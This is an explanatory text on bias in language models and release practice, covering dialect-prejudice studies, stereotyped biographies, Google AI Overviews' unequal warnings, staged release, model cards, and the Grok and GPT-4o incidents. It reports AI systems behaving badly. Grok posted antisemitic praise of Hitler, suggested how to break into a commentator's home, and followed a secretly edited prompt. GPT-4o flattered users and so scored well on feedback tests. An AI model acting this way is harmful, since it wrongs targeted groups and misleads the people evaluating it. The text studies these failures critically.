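Hofmann and colleagues demonstrated this in a 2024 Nature study, first released as *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024). They adapted a method from linguistics in which listeners judge the same speaker using two dialects. They paired each of about 2,000 tweets in African American English with a version in standard American English that meant the same. One pair differed in details such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". They put each text into a prompt that did not mention race, such as "A person who says … is", and measured how likely the model was to continue with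 particular adjectives.

For each adjective x, they calculated

score(x) = average over all pairs of log [P(x | African American English) / P(x | standard English)]

A score above zero means the model links the adjective more strongly with African American English. If "lazy" had a probability of 2 per cent after the African American English version and 1 per cent after the other, that pair would contribute log 2, or about 0.69.

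The team tested five families of model, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 favoured words such as "passionate" and "intelligent" when asked directly about Black people, but words such as "suspicious" and "aggressive" when given only the dialect. The associations with dialect were more negative than any recorded in surveys of white Americans' stereotypes going back to 1933.

The researchers then asked the models to make decisions about speakers instead of choosing adjectives for them. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, and the occupations they linked most strongly with standard English tended to require a university degree. In a hypothetical criminal trial where the only evidence was one text by the defendant, the models chose conviction for 68.7 per cent of the texts in African American English and 62.1 per cent of those in standard English.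 When the defendant had committed murder and the models had to choose between life in prison and death, they chose death for 27.7 per cent of the texts in African American English and 22.8 per cent of those in standard English.

These figures show that dialect alone changes the decision, and in which direction. They do not estimate what would happen in a real trial, because courts do not decide cases from a tweet. To check whether the models were reacting to informal or ungrammatical writing in general, the researchers tested spelling errors and other dialects, and concluded that neither could fully account for the effect.

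Training on human feedback, which rewards answers people prefer, did little to reduce prejudice against the dialect. The team compared GPT-3, which had not had this training, with GPT-3.5, which had. The later model was much more positive about Black people when asked directly, but its associations with the dialect showed no clear improvement. The comparison is imperfect because the two models also differed in other ways. A plausible explanation is that raters can penalise an insult, but they see one answer at a time, and suggesting a lower-status job looks offensive only when compared with the suggestion for somebody else. Larger models understood the dialect better but showed stronger prejudice against it.

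Later studies have found similar patterns elsewhere. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025), Bui and colleagues found that all the models they tested associated speakers of seven German dialects with negative traits. In this case, though, the bias was worse when the models were told that someone spoke a dialect than when they were shown the dialect itself. A plausible reason is that developers have trained their models to be careful about race in America but have paid little attention to German dialects. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025), Bai and colleagues used word associations and paired choices to test eight models that do well on ordinary bias tests, and found stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. In one typical result, models recommended candidates with African or Arabic names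 for clerical work and candidates with white-sounding names for supervisory posts.

This matters wherever a model ranks people. An employer who checks a screening tool by swapping the names on a résumé will miss a penalty for the applicant's dialect. The employer would also have to vary the dialect, for instance in cover letters or interview transcripts.

### Stereotypes about Jews

Some stereotypes consist largely of compliments. Gal Gutman and Michael Gilead studied one in *American Psychologist*, and Jeffay (2026) described their results in June in *AI regurgitates antisemitic tropes reflecting human bias, study finds*. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, produce 126 typically Jewish names and 126 non-Jewish ones, then write a 100-word biography for each that included the person's occupation, home, and good and bad traits. They removed the names and every reference to religion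 and had a different model rate the characters.

The characters who had started with Jewish names came out as more competent, privileged, dominant and obsessive, and less warm and likeable. The pattern also appeared with DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli study finds that AI regurgitates antisemitic stereotypes*. When the researchers asked which fictional characters fitted the two profiles, the "Jewish" list included Hannibal Lecter and Michael Corleone, and the other list included Charlie Brown and Marge Simpson.

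The instructions encouraged some stereotyping, because they told the model to imagine itself as a novelist good at choosing names to suit a character. A model asked for a plain biography might stereotype less. But the second model was never given the names, so the difference must have been in the biographies themselves. Most of them would probably pass any filter, since describing one lawyer as brilliant but distant isn't offensive. The pattern appears only across many biographies, so a developer has to generate them in bulk and compare the groups to find it.

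### AI Overviews in August 2026

From about 20 August 2026, Google's AI Overviews told people who typed "I'm alone with an African" to lock the door, move somewhere safe and call the emergency services. Tangermann and Christian got similar warnings for people from India and several other countries. For a Briton, the answer suggested making a cup of tea. The answers contained no slurs, and the safety advice would be sensible for someone in danger.

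Google replied on X the same day, saying that the results "aren't what they should be" and that it was working on improvements. It added that results could vary a lot between searches and that the warnings were not unique to any one group, according to Islam Channel's *I am alone with a Muslim*. Shopifreaks' *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews* (2026) reports that Google also told Futurism the word "alone" had triggered a safety flag. By that explanation, the warnings were false positives from a system meant to help people in trouble.

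Some evidence supports Google's account. After Futurism contacted the company, the searches for nationalities gave neutral answers, but a search about being alone with someone from Virginia Beach, an American city, still produced the warning. Some results also did not fit the racial pattern from the start. Euronews mentions a search about a Haitian that returned the answer that nationality makes no difference.

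But the flag cannot be the whole explanation, because every search contained the word "alone", including those about Britons and Norwegians. Either chance or the name of the group must also have determined which searches ended in a warning. Mitra thought that location, time and user almost certainly affected the results, and that Google might also be sampling from several possible answers. If warnings appeared at random in half of all searches, a person who searched once for each of five Western and five non-Western groups would have a one in 1,024 chance of getting warnings for exactly the five non-Western ones. But if thousands of people tried, a few would get that result, and their screenshots would be the ones that spread. Settling the question would take many repeated searches for each group, which Google could easily run, but it has not published any.

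A test of other products makes pure chance a less likely explanation. Euronews reports that the French outlet Next put similar prompts to the chatbots Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude. All three favoured Western nationalities over several African ones. All three also flagged Roma people as dangerous, though ChatGPT and Claude did so only after Next had turned the statement into a question. Most likely, both causes contributed, with the word "alone" allowing the search to be read as a question about danger and associations in the training data making that reading more probable for some groups than for others.

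Google had given a different explanation for a similar complaint weeks earlier. In July, AI Overviews answered the questions "is it ok to only want a white doctor?" and "is it ok to only want a black doctor?" differently, and Google blamed the websites the answer drew on, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026). Sources and safety flags can both cause unequal answers. Google could have caught either problem before users did by asking the same question about different groups and comparing the answers. This test would also have exposed Gemini's refusals in 2024.

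By 26 August the same searches gave different answers. Islam Channel found that the answer about being alone with a Muslim was now that it is "completely normal, safe". This is an improvement, but as with the repair to Google Photos, the company changed the outputs people had complained about. The Virginia Beach result suggests that it did not at first change the flag itself.

Google cannot simply switch the flag off, because some people who search for help when alone with someone really are in danger. Its AI search features also let harmful output through. In July, researchers ran more than 2,600 searches on accounts set up for children aged 11 and 15. The features failed all five of the test's limits on severe harm, and gave instructions for making deepfakes that children could use for bullying, according to Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026). A better flag would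 respond to signs of danger in the search, such as a threat or an injury, and give the same answer whichever nationality the user names.

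## Releasing in stages and publishing test results

Google could change the answers in AI Overviews within days because the system runs on Google's own computers. A company that lets people download its model cannot change the copies they already have, so the way a developer releases a system limits what it can fix later. Before people start using a system, its published test results are often all they have to judge it by.

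### What each kind of access allows

Solaiman ranks releases by how much access outsiders get. Solaiman counts staged release as a separate level, but the table leaves it out because a developer can widen any kind of access in stages.

| Access | What outsiders can do | What the developer can see | What the developer can correct or withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Read what the developer chooses to publish | All use, since only its own staff use the model | Everything |
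| Hosted on a website or app | Ask questions and read answers | Conversations and accounts | The model, its filters or the whole service |
| Programming interface | Connect their own software, and sometimes tune the model | Each customer's requests | The same, and it can limit or cut off a single customer |
| Downloadable | Run and alter their own copies, and remove the filters | Very little | Future versions, but not existing copies |
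| Fully open | Also inspect the training data and code | Very little | Future versions, but not existing copies |

Tighter control makes outside checks harder. Solaiman notes that developers of closed systems can choose flattering examples, such as pictures of only animals or human silhouettes, which reveal little about social bias. Outsiders can examine a hosted chatbot more easily, but an ordinary chat window does not show the word probabilities that Hofmann and colleagues used to measure prejudice against a dialect.

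A developer can also restrict access to approved people, but those people may share passwords or copy the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In 2022 Stability AI planned to host its image generator, Stable Diffusion, for a while before releasing the weights, but somebody leaked them 12 days after the hosted version appeared.

Downloadable models are not fully transparent either. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Outsiders can measure bias in such a model but may be unable to trace it to its source.

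### GPT-2

The first prominent staged release of a language model was OpenAI's GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI feared people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. The company released a version with 124 million adjustable numbers in February 2019, followed by versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November.

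Larger models tend to write more convincingly, so OpenAI expected the smallest version to be the least useful for deception. It planned to study how people used each version before deciding whether to release the next. OpenAI also hoped the delay would give other researchers time to prepare defences and the public time to grow more suspicious of what it read. In May, OpenAI published sample texts from all four versions so that researchers could look for bias and train programs to recognise machine-written text.

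Four outside organisations studied GPT-2 under agreements with OpenAI. The University of Oregon developed tests for bias, Cornell University studied whether people believed the model's text, the University of Texas worked on detecting that text, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute examined how extremists might use the model.

OpenAI's staff also watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of disinformation and organised hatred. They cited Tay as their example of the harm unskilled attackers can do. GPT-2 did not learn from its users, so they thought trolls were unlikely to corrupt its training data, but trolls could still prompt it to write something vile. The staff found people discussing misuse and a few explicit plans for it, but no clear evidence that anyone was sharing malicious code. This discussion had declined by mid-May.

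Some researchers called OpenAI's warnings a publicity stunt, and others complained that withholding the model stopped them from studying it. OpenAI's own findings partly support both criticisms. Solaiman and colleagues believed that press coverage of the first announcement had prompted the discussion of misuse, so the warnings may have drawn attention to the danger. Most researchers also could not get the full model for nine months. But OpenAI did release every version and publish what it and its partners had found, which it would not have needed to do for publicity alone.

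It is less clear whether the delay prevented any harm. Skilled attackers, such as governments, would not have discussed their plans on public forums. Students at Brown University published a similar model before OpenAI had finished releasing its own, partly to show that they could. OpenAI's staff concluded that secrecy could not work for long. Mozilla estimated that open models were about four months behind closed ones in 2026, so a company that holds back a leading model can expect to gain roughly that much time.

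Testing a small version first can also mislead the developer about bias. Hofmann and colleagues later found that larger models showed stronger prejudice against African American English, so a reassuring result from a small model is weak evidence that a larger one will do as well.

Another weakness is that the developer chooses who gets early access, and researchers might fear losing it if they publish unflattering results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" to choose the early users. The board could pick people the company would not have thought of or would have preferred to avoid.

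### Galactica and the pressure after ChatGPT

In November 2022, by contrast, Meta published Galactica, a language model for scientists, and opened a public demo at the same time. According to the paper *Galactica* (2022), the developers trained the model on a carefully selected collection of scientific knowledge instead of text gathered indiscriminately from the internet. It scored 68.2 per cent on a test of equations, compared with 49.0 per cent for GPT-3, but still got almost a third of the equations wrong.

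Meta withdrew the demo within days. Scientists who had tried it reported that it wrote false or biased text in the confident style of a research paper, and they worried that readers would mistake it for real science. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, complained that people were misusing the demo for fun. The developers had warned users that the model could make things up.

That warning was a reasonable precaution for people using the demo, but it did not protect anyone who later came across the text elsewhere. Meta closed the demo but left the model available for researchers to download, although it could monitor and filter only the demo.

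OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of the same month. According to a common account, fear of another Tay had kept large companies from releasing their chatbots, and ChatGPT's success then made waiting too risky. Some evidence from the time supports this. The Washington Post reported in January 2023 that large technology companies had been nervous since failures such as Tay. In December 2022, CNBC reported that Google's managers had told staff the company risked more damage to its reputation than a start-up did. Solaiman's timeline shows that developers increasingly restricted access to their language models after GPT-2, and that Google and DeepMind kept the most systems closed.

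But fear of racist output cannot be the whole explanation. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, also gave factual errors as a reason for caution, and these matter a great deal to a company that sells advertising beside search results. Microsoft released Zo only nine months after Tay, and Meta released BlenderBot 3 and Galactica before ChatGPT succeeded. LeCun later said BlenderBot was boring because Meta had made it safe, which suggests that caution shaped the product but did not stop the launch.

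The evidence that competition sped up releases is stronger. Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023, and Microsoft presented the new Bing the next day. Competition still affects safety promises. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approach certain danger limits. Some of these companies made their pledges depend on what competitors do.

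Companies still restrict some models, though now mainly because of their hacking abilities. According to *Behold Mythos!*, in 2026 Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners and offered paying users Claude Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards. The Future of Life Institute reports that the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. In November, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) reported that OpenAI had limited its cybersecurity model to vetted users.

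### The cost of learning from the public

Supporters of gradual release argue that real users reveal faults that developers cannot anticipate in a laboratory, and that a small first audience limits the damage. Microsoft defended its Bing preview this way. Critics reply that the company learns from errors that harm the public.

In a staged release, members of the public encounter rare faults before the developer learns of them. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault, the developer needs enough conversations for it to occur about three times on average, however rare it is. If only one person in ten reports the fault, it has to occur about 30 times on average for the developer to have the same chance of learning about it.

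Releasing in stages still helps, because the developer can stop after a few failures and fix the system before a full launch causes many more. This only works if the developer reads the reports, and Microsoft overlooked early complaints about Sydney.

Three insulting answers may be acceptable if the users knew the chatbot was experimental, but three wrongful arrests are not, and the people whom a police search misidentifies never agreed to take part. The first users also seldom represent everyone. If a company starts with English speakers, it will discover faults in Persian only when Persian speakers get access, and they will then be testing what the company considers a finished product.

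### Datasheets and model cards

Publishing test results lets some people avoid a faulty system before it harms them. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed a document for every dataset, covering why and how it was collected, what it contains and its recommended uses. The idea came from electronics, where manufacturers supply each component with a sheet describing its test results and recommended uses.

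*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) lists some of the questions a datasheet should answer, including whether the data identify groups such as genders or races, and whether the data came directly from the people they describe or through somebody else. To answer the second question, Scatter Lab would have had to say that it got many of Lee Luda's training messages from only one of the two people in a conversation.

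A model card does the same for a model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a document of one or two pages with nine sections.

| Section | What it should tell the reader |
|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model, when, and how this version differs from earlier ones |
| Intended use | Which tasks and users the model is for, and which uses to avoid |
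| Factors | Which groups of people, equipment and conditions could affect its errors |
| Metrics | How the developer measured errors, why it chose those measures, and where it set thresholds |
| Evaluation data | What the developer tested the model on |
| Training data | What the model learned from, as far as the developer can disclose it |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups |
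| Ethical considerations | Possible harms and what the developer did about them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns, such as groups missing from the tests |

Mitchell and colleagues were responding to Buolamwini's work on face analysis, among other cases. They complained that customers could not learn of such errors until the people affected reported them. They required results for combinations of groups because of a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The women the company hired as secretaries were all white, and the Black people it hired for factory work were all men. The judges reasoned that because the company hired both women and Black people, it could not have discriminated against Black women.

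The other sections would also have helped in earlier disputes. Broward County could have learned from a section on intended use whether COMPAS's recidivism score was suitable for people awaiting trial. A section on metrics would include the threshold for a match, which the Home Office refuses to disclose for its police searches.

A card is only as good as the tests it reports, and the developer chooses those tests. Mitchell and colleagues also allowed large exceptions. They accepted that companies might be unable to describe their training data, and said that companies should not have to reveal proprietary methods in a card.

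Many chatbot developers now publish system cards, which can cover the whole product as well as the model. Test results can differ between the two. In its card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model handled harmful requests better on the company's own website, where the system prompt contains safety instructions. A business that uses the model without those instructions should expect worse results.

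### Late and missing cards

A card published after launch cannot help people decide whether to start using a system. In 2025 several leading companies published their cards late or left out important details.

Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. It said it had tested the model beforehand and would publish a report later, but Fortune (2025) found that it had not done so by 9 April. Google published a short card later in April. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes an expert on AI governance who called the card "meager". Google published a longer report in late June. In August, Fortune (2025) reported that British lawmakers had accused Google of a breach of trust and that critics said the delay appeared to break several public pledges.

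OpenAI published the card for its Deep Research tool weeks after launch. It published none for GPT-4.1, saying the model was not one of its most advanced. That exemption makes sense for dangers that only a very capable model poses, but a weaker model can be just as biased. Critics also found Meta's report on Llama 4 too short.

xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. This was the month in which Grok praised Hitler. A card for Grok 4 existed by September, because xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) refers to it. The refusal test that xAI describes there measures whether the model will help with serious crimes, such as distributing images of child abuse. A chatbot could pass that test and still praise Hitler, since praising someone is not helping with a crime.

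The largest American companies documented their models more regularly in 2026. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, in the week it released the model. Six days later it added a warning that finding no failures in its tests did not prove the model reliable in other settings. Google DeepMind's list of its cards, *Model cards*, included Gemini 4 Argon in late November but not Gemini 4 Carbon, which had recently led a prominent ranking of models. Google may have published the information on Carbon elsewhere.

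Chinese companies publish far less. China Economic Review reported in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) that the research firm SemiAnalysis had examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. The firm found safety test results for 31 of them, and only nine had results published at or before launch. The companies may have run tests that they did not publish. The count does not include American companies, so it does not measure the difference between the two countries.

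### Bias results in current cards

Current cards are much longer than Mitchell and colleagues proposed. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) collected 22 model and system cards in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* and found that the system cards averaged about 30,700 words. They describe Grok 4.6 as the first Grok model with extensive documentation. They still found the cards hard to compare because companies run different tests, or run the same test under different conditions.

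Some of the cards report on bias. One from Anthropic has separate sections on political bias, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. This benchmark describes two people from different groups and asks, for example, which of them committed a crime. When the text does not contain the answer, the model should reply that it cannot tell. A common bias score for these questions is

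(1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped answers / answers that name a person − 1)

Suppose a model gives the correct answer, "cannot tell", in 950 of 1,000 cases, names the person who fits the stereotype in 40 and names the other person in 10. Its score is 0.05 × (2 × 0.8 − 1) = 0.03, where 0 means no measured bias and 1 is the worst possible score. The model looks nearly unbiased, although it chose the person who fits the stereotype in 80% of its guesses. The benchmark also cannot detect prejudice that appears only when a model responds to a dialect or writes hundreds of biographies.

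Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests whether the model treats opposing political views with equal depth and quality. This does not measure racial bias, so a model could do perfectly on the test and still recommend lower-status jobs to Black applicants.

For hateful output, developers mostly report whether their models refuse harmful requests. OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* describes tests of whether its models comply with requests for hateful content, and says that OpenAI's system cards include these tests. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. According to Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1, the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but it gave bad answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

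Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports its results for safety, tone and needless refusals as percentage changes, which show whether the model improved but not how often it fails. These results can't be compared with the figures in earlier cards. None of these refusal tests would have caught the unequal warnings in AI Overviews, because the users had not asked for anything hateful.

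### Measuring disclosure

The most detailed comparison of what companies disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about their main models. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers 13 companies. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

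Scores fell partly because the researchers replaced many of the questions and scored some companies for the first time, including xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Companies had also earned many points in 2024 by sending the researchers unpublished information, and several did not submit a report in 2025. But some companies also disclosed less than in 2024, and most of the companies scored in both years lost points. Meta lost 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6 and Anthropic 5.

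Companies were most secretive about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models and with what effects. They published many test results, but often without enough detail for others to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Such overlap can hide bias, because a model trained on a test's questions may give the approved answers to them and still be biased when a user asks something new.

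In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a B+ for sharing information, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, Meta a D+, and the other five companies it graded a D or D−. These grades are only a rough guide to testing, since they also reflect companies' positions on regulation and whether they endorsed a public statement on superintelligence.

Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to businesses were considerably more open than those selling to consumers. A likely reason is that a business customer can demand test results before signing a contract, while someone using a free chatbot cannot. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest developers want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one.

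Cards can still work well for systems with a single task. In November 2026 OpenAI released a program that detects images of child sexual abuse, along with a card describing its tests. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, including Margaret Mitchell, welcomed the card in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (2026) because online platforms had depended on a few such programs whose makers published little about their accuracy. A platform that knows how often the program is wrong can decide which images a person needs to check before it accuses anyone of a crime.

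## Controlling changes after launch

A system card reports tests of one version of a product, and the developer may change that version the following week, even if the model stays the same. A chatbot's answer also depends on its system prompt, its settings, any posts or web pages the software fetches, and the code that combines all of this into one text for the model to continue. Changing any of these may give users a combination that nobody has tested, so a change to a live system needs the same care as any other release.

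The system prompt is especially sensitive because the model reads it before every answer. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) quotes Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, as saying that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond".

Even an innocuous instruction can make a model perform worse. In April 2026 Anthropic wanted shorter answers from Claude Code, its programming tool, so it told the model to keep final replies to 100 words unless a task needed more. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that this instruction had passed several weeks of internal tests. When users complained that the tool had got worse, the company ran broader tests, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop in performance. Anthropic removed the instruction four days after releasing it. Changes outside the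 prompt can also cause faults. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* describes how an upgrade to the software that runs Anthropic's models made some of Claude Opus 4.1's answers worse for 56.5 hours in August 2025.

Changes can interact, so testing each one separately is not enough. Ten changes need only ten separate tests, but they form 45 pairs and 1,024 possible combinations. The developer must test the combination it plans to release, and test it again after any late addition, but it does not have to test every other combination.

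### Grok in May 2025

xAI had got into the habit of correcting Grok's embarrassing answers through the system prompt. In February 2025, according to 80,000 Hours, Grok said that Donald Trump and Elon Musk deserved the death penalty. xAI added an instruction to stop this, and users soon got round it. Days later, users found that another instruction told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer, Igor Babuschkin, said that an employee had made this change thinking it would help, and that the company reversed it when users pointed it out.

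On 14 May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, the unfounded claim that somebody is organising the killing of the country's white people. When a user asked about a baseball pitcher's pay, Grok discussed attacks on white farmers and did not mention baseball. This went on for several hours. xAI then announced that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3.15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The person had bypassed the company's review process. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that xAI did not name the person.

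According to Informed Comment (2025), independent researchers produced similar answers by prefacing ordinary questions with an instruction to treat the claims as true. The software supplies the system prompt with every question, so an instruction about South Africa can affect an answer about baseball. The experiment supports xAI's account that an edited prompt caused the fault, but it cannot show who made the edit or why.

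xAI made three promises. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and prevent employees from changing them without review. It would also set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock, which Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes as a way to catch what automated systems miss.

### Sixteen hours in July

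On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. That weekend the company added two lines to Grok's published prompt, instructing it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

At about 11 p.m. California time on Monday 7 July, xAI changed code that the Grok account on X depended on. The change unexpectedly added old instructions that the company had stopped using. It was already Tuesday morning in Poland, where users who asked about politics began to get obscene insults instead of the usual neutral summaries.

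Later that morning in California, a fake account under the name Cindy Steinberg celebrated the deaths of children in Texas floods. Grok replied with an antisemitic catchphrase about Jewish surnames. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler. It then called itself "MechaHitler". Other users got it to write violent sexual fantasies about Will Stancil, a left-wing commentator, and to suggest how to break into his home. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that Poland planned to complain to the European Commission and that Turkey blocked some access to Grok.

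xAI noticed the posts on Tuesday morning but did not disable Grok's text replies until 3.13 p.m., about 16 hours after the change. 80,000 Hours reports that the company still did not know about the accidental change at that point.

### How the old instructions worked

xAI looked for the cause by ablation, removing or altering parts of the system to see whether the fault disappeared. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces the three passages the company blamed.

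Grok's instructions included a line describing it as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". This gave Grok less reason to decline hateful requests for being offensive, because causing offence now counted as following instructions.

Another passage read, "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging". This could discourage Grok from refusing, since refusals are rarely engaging, and encourage it to join in angry threads, as people tend to do. xAI said the instructions led Grok to ignore its core values in some cases to make a reply engaging.

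The remaining passage told Grok to understand a post's tone, context and language and "Reflect that in your response". If a neo-Nazi had written the post, Grok was now supposed to reply in a neo-Nazi's tone. xAI said this made Grok prioritize matching earlier posts in a thread over answering responsibly or refusing. Each hateful reply also became part of the thread that Grok would match next, so the effect could compound. 80,000 Hours suggests Grok may also have found its own viral posts when it searched X.

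Copying a user's tone is not always so harmful. In one exchange from *@GrokSet* (2026), a collection of Grok's conversations on X, a user swore at Grok while asking why a dead animal's feet moved in boiling water. Grok swore back and gave a scientific explanation. A tester who saw only conversations like that might have thought the tone instruction was safe.

xAI's explanation is plausible, but it may be incomplete. Engadget notes that some of the Nazi references came without prompting, which is harder to explain as mirroring. Read, in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, thought that new training data had probably contributed along with a badly worded prompt. He also suggested that Grok was trying to resemble Musk. 80,000 Hours cites evidence that xAI had quietly started using a new model over the weekend. The company told Congress that no change to the model or its training was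 involved.

The order of events also raises doubt about whether the old instructions caused all of the offensive replies. In *No, Grok, No*, the blogger thezvi says that Grok blamed Jewish film executives for "subversive" themes before it praised Hitler. If Grok posted any of these earlier replies before 11 p.m. on 7 July, the old instructions cannot have caused them. However, thezvi found no reports of similar behaviour in the private version of Grok, which supports xAI's claim that the fault lay in the setup of the public account.

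xAI could separate these explanations with four runs of the same few hundred posts. It would use the model from before the holiday weekend and the model from 8 July, each with and without the old instructions. If the instructions were the whole cause, both models would produce hateful replies with them and neither would without them.

### The May promises

The July failure came less than two months after xAI had promised better controls.

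| Promise in May | What happened in July |
|---|---|
| Publish the system prompts | xAI did so, and outsiders could read the lines added over the holiday weekend. They learned about the old instructions only from xAI's explanation afterwards |
| Stop employees from changing the prompt without review | A change to the surrounding code altered the instructions. xAI's public explanation did not mention whether a second person had reviewed it |
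| Watch Grok's answers around the clock | Polish users noticed the change while it was night in California. xAI noticed in the morning, and Grok kept posting into the afternoon |

xAI kept the first promise, but publication helps only if the published prompt contains everything the model is told. The evidence on review is unclear. A rule that covered edits to the prompt could have been in force and still have missed a code change with the same effect. The monitoring either was not in place or did not work, since a team on duty overnight should have seen what users in Poland saw.

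A developer can guard against hidden instructions by having the software compare the full text sent to the model with the version reviewers approved. If the two differ, the software can stop the chatbot from posting. This check works even if nobody notices that a code change has altered the prompt.

### xAI's defence and the objections to it

On 10 July, House members from both parties wrote to Musk asking what xAI had changed before the 4 July announcement. Their letter, which Congressman Gottheimer's office published in *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Sound the Alarm* (2025), also asked why people should not conclude that the posts reflected patterns in Grok's training data, given how readily they appeared once some filters were gone.

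Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, replied in August in a letter obtained by Jewish Insider, calling the episode "a bug, plain and simple". She wrote that the fault was confined to the software connecting Grok to X, and that the company had deleted the instructions and added pre-release tests. Tom Suozzi, one of the members who led the inquiry, said he was encouraged by the thorough response, but warned that companies racing to build successful products had to guard against bigoted output.

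Lim's answer about the model does not settle the members' question. The model may have been the same on 7 and 8 July, but instructions can only make a model write what it is already able to write. Training had left Grok able to produce fluent Nazi propaganda, and the old instructions made it do so in public.

Lim also said that xAI carries out extensive evaluations before any update. But these offered no protection against an accidental update, because a company cannot evaluate an update it does not know it has made. On 21 July, 16 senators and House members had sent a second letter about this. In the version on the website of Senator Hickenlooper's office (2025), they ask which tests xAI completes before updating Grok, whether it followed a different process in May or July, and whether it saw any warning signs before either update. They also ask which checks on prompt changes the company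 had introduced since May.

Some critics blamed the aim of making Grok less "politically correct" more than the bug. Techdirt's *Grok Becomes ‘MechaHitler,’ Twitter Becomes X* argues that the two lines added to the published prompt over the holiday weekend probably contributed. Mahadevan similarly told Czopek that if a company makes its chatbot more politically incorrect, it will get a flood of politically incorrect posts.

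thezvi doubted that this published line could have caused so much by itself, and was confident that adding it to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have had the same result. He wrote this before xAI disclosed the old instructions, which went much further. The published line at least required claims to be well substantiated, and nothing in the three passages xAI later blamed did.

The bug explains why the old instructions were active on 8 July, but not why somebody at xAI had written them. The dispute is partly about these two separate questions. At some point the company had wanted a chatbot willing to offend people it considered politically correct. That is very different from wanting one that praised Hitler, but a developer with this aim has a particular reason to test for hateful output before each change.

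Evidence also suggests that prompts give only crude control over a model's politics. In New York Times tests summarised by The Decoder, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions by 11 July, but it still leaned left on subjects such as abortion. After the July posts, according to 80,000 Hours, Musk said that several hours of work had not produced a prompt that avoided both "MechaHitler" and the left-wing answers he disliked. xAI removed the permission to make politically incorrect claims from Grok 3's prompt, but The Decoder found a similar permission in the prompt for Grok 4, which launched the day after the scandal.

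### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users. The release was planned and the company had tested the model first, so a fault can pass through even a much fuller release process.

After the new version did well in fixed tests, OpenAI gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version. The measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between pairs of answers, and how people used the product. The new version seemed to do well in this test too.

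Flattery could easily improve those figures, because people often like being agreed with. The update had also used such clicks in training, so OpenAI was judging the model partly by the same reactions it had trained the model to produce. A model that had learned to please users too much could therefore pass this test by flattering them.

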